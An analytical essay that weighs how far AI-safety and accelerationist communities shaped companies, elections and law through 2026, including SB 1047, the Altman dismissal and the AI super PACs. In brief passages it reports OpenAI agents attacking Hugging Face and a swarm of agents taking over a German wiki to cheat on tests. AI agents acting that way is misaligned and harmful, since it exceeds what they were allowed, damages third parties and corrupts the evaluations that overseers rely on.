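Activists sometimes argue that they don't need to persuade most people, because a society changes once a committed minority reaches a certain size. One of the best-known sources for this idea is an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018.

Researchers put 194 people into ten online groups to play a naming game. In each round, they paired the players, showed both the same picture of a face and asked them to suggest a name for it. A pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced accomplices who always used a different one. The old name survived when accomplices made up less than about a quarter of a group, but when they reached a quarter, most of the other players switched.

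A simple model shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose players use whichever name most of their last 12 partners used. If 15% of a group are accomplices using the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, the chance that a player has seen the new name from most of those partners is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% are accomplices, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes further switches more likely, so a modest increase in the minority's size can change which name the whole group uses.

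This is weak evidence about opinions on policy. The players had no reason to prefer one name for a stranger's face over another, and they earned money by agreeing. By contrast, an investor in OpenAI loses money if governments halt AI development, even if many of her neighbours want a halt, and a voter who disagrees with those neighbours can vote the other way without penalty.

The game also had a committed minority on only one side, whereas PauseAI and e/acc push in opposite directions. Its players met at random. If accelerationists mostly talk to each other, they could account for a quarter of the conversations in their own circle and almost none elsewhere. The 25% threshold depends on the game's design, so there is no reason to expect the same figure in a country of 340 million people.

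### Opinion, attention and vocabulary

A campaign can change what people think about AI, how much attention they give it, or the words they use to discuss it, and it can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others.

Polls show that the public agreed with the safety community about the speed of AI development before most people could have heard of PauseAI. Agreeing also demands very little of people. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites a Yahoo/YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The blog's author wonders why people with this fear go on as before.

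Most people may rarely think about human extinction from AI, which would fit its last place in the Seismic Foundation's polling. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) found that 29% of Americans mentioned chatbots when asked which technology AI first brought to mind, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The question was about technology, so the answers are only a rough guide to what worries people. But they suggest that pollsters who ask about human extinction raise a subject few respondents had in mind.

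Coxon's resignation may therefore have affected attention more than opinion. PauseAI's sign-ups surged within days, which is little time to form a new opinion about AI. Many of the new supporters probably already thought AI was moving too fast, and the news made the problem feel urgent. Polling the same people before and after the resignation could check this, with questions on both whether they feared AI and whether it was among their main concerns. Videos by paid creators could work the same way, by reminding viewers of a fear they already have.

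Centola's experiment is most relevant to vocabulary. People who want to be understood benefit from using the same words as others, just as the players benefited from using the same name. The group can also be smaller than a country. Brooks and Dupuis identified 740 influential accounts on X, many of which journalists read, and a quarter of that group is 185 accounts.

By 2026 David Sacks was also using "doomer", one of the accelerationists' insults on Twitter. Only 2% of Americans think AI is advancing too slowly, so the word's spread doesn't show that the public came to share e/acc's opinions. But it may have affected how people behave. If Jasmine Sun is right that "doomer" is now Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, an engineer who fears AI has a reason to keep quiet at work. Researchers could test whether engineers do this by asking those at AI companies for their p(doom) in an anonymous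 survey, then asking what they would tell their colleagues.

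## The political record: influence on companies, elections and law

A word like "doomer" can spread through Silicon Valley without changing what any company or government does. Those decisions belong to directors, legislators, governors and the people who can get the president on the telephone. Members of the communities around AI have tried to reach all of them, and both admirers and enemies credit them with great success. A claim of influence is believable if it passes four tests:

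- Motive: the group wanted this outcome and said so beforehand.
- Access: it could reach the people who decided, or could impose a cost on them.
- Timing: it acted before they decided.
- No sufficient rival: nothing else would have produced the same decision without the group.

The last test, whether the outcome depended on the lobbying, is the hardest. Suppose that after a serious accident a government has an 80% chance of passing a safety law within a year, and that lobbying raises the chance to 90%. If the law passes, the lobbyists will take credit, but the chance that it depended on them is only one in nine (0.1 / 0.9).

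### A prediction from 2020

In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the Pentagon. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) asked why such campaigns had worked and whether they would keep working.

Part of his answer was that AI researchers formed an epistemic community with a shared policy aim. They had access to ministers and executives, and they got involved while the rules were still a technical matter that few politicians cared about.

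The other part was bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose without an agreement. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year because companies struggled to replace them. They were also willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had quit a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

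Belfield expected researchers to keep their access to decision-makers, but thought AI would become more political, which would make experts less influential. He left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would stay united as it grew. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was assessing a community he belonged to, but he included campaigns with no clear success, such as letters against technology companies' contracts with American immigration agencies.

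### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people blamed effective altruism. Four of the board's six members removed him; the other two were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Among the four, Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, had no comparable ties to the movement.

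The claim easily passes the test of access. The dismissal required four of the board's six votes, so it needed both Toner and McCauley, but it also needed the other two directors who voted for it.

The board's motive for removing Altman is much less clear. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had released ChatGPT without telling the board, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that trust had broken down and that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the reason for the removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

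Safety had some connection to the dispute. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she says Altman then tried to push her off the board. A director who fears catastrophe may also be less forgiving of a chief executive who misinforms her about safety. But any director might dismiss a chief executive she thinks is lying to her, and no public document shows that the effective altruism movement planned or requested the dismissal.

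Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Belfield's account of bargaining power explains this well. The staff could have emptied the company, and with Microsoft's offer, they had little to lose by leaving. Unlike Google's employees, who had used their power to stop a project, they used it to restore a chief executive. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Accelerationists on Twitter wanted Altman back too, but the staff's threat was enough without them.

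### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

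In California, outside groups known as sponsors often propose a bill and help draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped fund; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

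OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Their most specific complaint was that developers of open models could not control what other people did with those models. This is close to e/acc's argument for open access.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a company used its model for something risky, such as critical decisions. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

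The safety community passes all four tests for influence on the bill's drafting and passage through the legislature. Its members wanted such a law and helped draft it before the vote, and it is hard to see who else would have produced that text. ChatGPT's success would probably have led California to regulate AI anyway, but perhaps with a law about deepfakes or biased hiring software.

The veto is harder to attribute. Opponents wanted it, had access to the governor and acted in time. But Newsom's main stated objection, that the bill left out smaller models, points towards broader regulation, which Andreessen would have hated. Newsom may have chosen reasons that would offend fewer voters than saying the industry had asked him to veto the bill. He may also have worried about the state's economy, since he noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.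 Neither motive would have required him to believe in accelerationism. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

Each side accused the other of hiding commercial motives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety, and he gave up his stake after critics pointed this out. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Fei-Fei Li's start-up. David Sacks later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Regulatory capture here means using rules to hold back competitors. The charge fits SB 1047 poorly, because the bill's $100 million threshold would have put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spared almost every start-up.

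### Super PACs and the midterms

In August 2025 opponents of such laws formed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife are also among the largest donors.

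A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That restriction has limited effect, because money for policy work can free other donations for campaigning.

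Leading the Future says that it and its affiliates have raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Filings tracked by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, show that the group's main super PACs have raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million. The higher figure may include pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

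The largest fight was in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. On the industry's side, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. According to an earlier version of the Citation Needed tracker, Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by then, a third of it on opposing Democrats, and nearly all of that third went to opposing Bores.

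Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The loss makes Leading the Future appear to pass the tests, but the network did not defeat Bores's policy, and voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unconnected with AI.

Deterring other politicians may have been the real purpose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. If this worked, some bills were never introduced and so do not appear in any record. Researchers could look for the effect by checking whether state legislators planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026 than colleagues with no such plans.

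Both networks then mostly withdrew. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said instead that primaries are better value because fewer voters know the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

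On 3 November the Democrats won control of Congress. These were some of the races in which the two AI networks had spent money during the year:

| Candidate | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina (Senate) | Leading the Future and a linked committee, in support | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future, in support | $590,000 | Lost |
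| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Leading the Future, in support | Over $500,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Leading the Future, in support (primary) | Over $300,000 | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First, in support (primary) | Over $1.6 million | Won |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the network that backed the candidate. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost, so Public First had little reason to call the night a crushing blow to the industry alone. Its best result may be Scott Wiener's House race, where it helped indirectly by giving $3 million to a committee supporting him. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was ahead when UA.News reported on the race.

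Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). By White's count, crypto and AI committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). That result mainly reflects crypto, which supplied $170.5 million of the roughly $250 million the two industries spent (White, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026).

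Losses can also make donors look less influential than they are. Donors sent Graham money in the final weeks because the seat suddenly looked vulnerable, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Donors who step in late to help endangered candidates will often lose, even if their advertisements win votes.

AI may have contributed to the Republicans' loss of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and in an exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes successful Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on unease about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks the backlash helped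 decide important races.

There is another strong explanation, however. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Voters who called AI a major factor may have had several others. Their anger about AI was also mostly over electricity bills, jobs and powerful companies. Safety advocates gained allies from that anger, but polls had found the public worried about the speed of AI development well before the campaign, and almost no candidates ran on the danger of extinction.

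### Fellows and an adviser

Funding people who work in government costs far less than an election campaign. At an effective altruism event in 2017, Jason Matheny, then at an American intelligence research agency, encouraged members to take government jobs and said even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". Matheny later worked in the Biden White House and then ran the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. Open Philanthropy gave RAND millions of dollars and helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices and federal agencies.

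Access and motive are therefore well documented, but influence is harder to show. A fellow who drafts a memo for a senator is one of many people advising her, and her office chose to take the fellow. An unnamed former defence official told Fox News, in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny set out to "infiltrate" think tanks and government. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and that it did not see AI mainly as an existential threat.

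The strongest evidence of influence is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to shape it, including its requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a "special government employee", a temporary post limited to 130 days' work a year. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded the limit (Mintz (2025)). In November, Sacks put the size of the supposed "Doomer Industrial Complex" at $1 billion, according to Fortune (Roytburg (2025)). He gave up the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of a White House advisory council.

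Sacks's clearest success came after that, in May 2026. Officials had spent months preparing an order that would have subjected AI models to a lengthy government review. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, surprising the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sacks had a motive and access to Trump, and the timing fits. No other cause is obvious, because senior officials had expected Trump to sign. His success was only partial, since Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a shorter version.

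This episode can be explained without e/acc. Sacks's firm owned stakes in many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. He may sincerely believe that regulation would lose America the race with China, and investors with similar beliefs would have given Trump the same advice even if e/acc had never existed.

The order was largely a response to what AI could now do. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order of 2 June and a national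 security memorandum four days later as a shift towards caution. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could devastate banks, a concern he could have reached without Yudkowsky's arguments.

### September 2026

Amodei called for slower development three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Singer recounts this sequence in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column defending the movement his work inspired. His account begins in July, with the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

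Coxon passes the first three tests. He wanted AI companies to slow down, even suggesting a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he knew people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He was also hard to dismiss as self-interested, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would do later.

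He does not pass the fourth. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, including the July attack, and he probably needed more than three days to work out his three-stage plan. Coxon's views were also common inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. If Amodei was already planning to publish that month, Coxon may have affected the date, and he certainly affected how many people were paying attention.

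Even the attention his resignation received had other causes. The weekend before he resigned, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a base for cheating in tests (LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*). A similar resignation a year earlier might have reached only a few thousand people who already agreed.

Some AI company employees spoke out without resigning, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Belfield borrowed a distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (trying to change an organisation from inside). Voice works best if managers believe that exit might follow. A chief executive who receives a letter from people who will stay whatever happens learns what they think, but does not risk losing them. Anthropic's chief executive also publicly favoured the direction in which this letter pushed, so it may have helped him more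 than it constrained him.

Trump rejected the call to slow down. He said on 14 September that the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of Sacks's podcast. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had recently persuaded him to shelve a plan for an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times.

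Axios revealed that a memo attacking effective altruism had circulated in the White House. According to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), the memo called the movement catastrophist and its ideology globalist and cult-like. The memo is good evidence that officials considered effective altruists important, but not that they were right.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce those promises in court.

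Both camps could claim credit for the accord. Safety advocates had wanted outsiders to inspect AI companies for years, and Anthropic's executives were speaking regularly to the White House. Sacks and his allies had wanted to avoid binding rules, and there were none. The four tests cannot show how much credit each camp deserves, partly because Wiles, Bessent and other officials had been meeting almost daily since the summer to discuss safeguards of their own.

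Belfield's forecast holds up fairly well against these events. AI researchers kept their access, and the issue became so political that a president attacked their philosophy by name. Cohesion, the main unknown in his forecast, broke down in several ways. He had counted ethics and safety researchers as one community, but each group now mostly writes papers among themselves. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive financed opposing election campaigns.

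He also did not foresee that AI would start taking over part of the research, which might weaken workers most. He worried instead that universities would train more people. A company that needs 1,000 researchers has a serious problem if 100 threaten to leave, but it can let them go if AI can soon do the work of 300. The employees best placed to slow AI down may therefore have less power each year they wait.

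### Ideas, commercial interest or events

One account of this history is that subcultures supplied the ideas. The evidence for it is strongest in the case of SB 1047 and the vocabulary of the whole debate. People in the safety community had worked out what an outside evaluation or a shutdown requirement might look like years before officials asked for one. There is no comparable example of e/acc supplying a policy idea. Andreessen's manifesto praised e/acc's founders, but his super PAC promotes national rules that override state laws, which is an ordinary request from a business that operates in 50 states.

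A more cynical account says that companies use these ideas as cover. OpenAI's record gives this some support, because Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models in 2023 and the company opposed a much weaker state law the next year, though it said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It spends money and loses White House goodwill by backing Public First, and a slowdown would delay products it wants to sell. But a reputation for caution also attracts customers and staff, and the part of Amodei's plan that would hurt its business most, common limits on development, takes effect only if rivals accept it. A better test of his sincerity would be whether Anthropic ever gives up a lead it could have kept.

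The third account is that events caused most of the change, and it explains the timing better than the other two. Safety advocates had made roughly the same arguments since long before 2023, through letters, fellowships and street protests, but the Trump administration ignored them until Mythos could find security flaws and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. E/acc's arguments against regulation did not get weaker in 2026 either, but officials now had something new to fear.

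But the same event can prompt different remedies. In response to the July attack, Amodei proposed limits on development, while Trump proposed a strong president. The safety community also influenced which events became public. Anthropic tested Mythos for dangerous abilities and withheld it partly because many of its founders and staff had spent years thinking about such dangers. A company without that history might have released the model and left customers to discover what it could do. The third account therefore correctly explains why governments acted in 2026, but it understates how much existing ideas affected what they did.

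The Congress elected in November does not sit until January 2027, so by December its members had made promises but passed no laws. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. The laws the new majority passes will help to distinguish between the accounts. Bills about electricity prices and lost jobs would reflect voters' anger about those issues. A bill requiring outside tests of the most powerful models would reflect more the influence of the people who drafted SB 1047, because very few voters asked for one.
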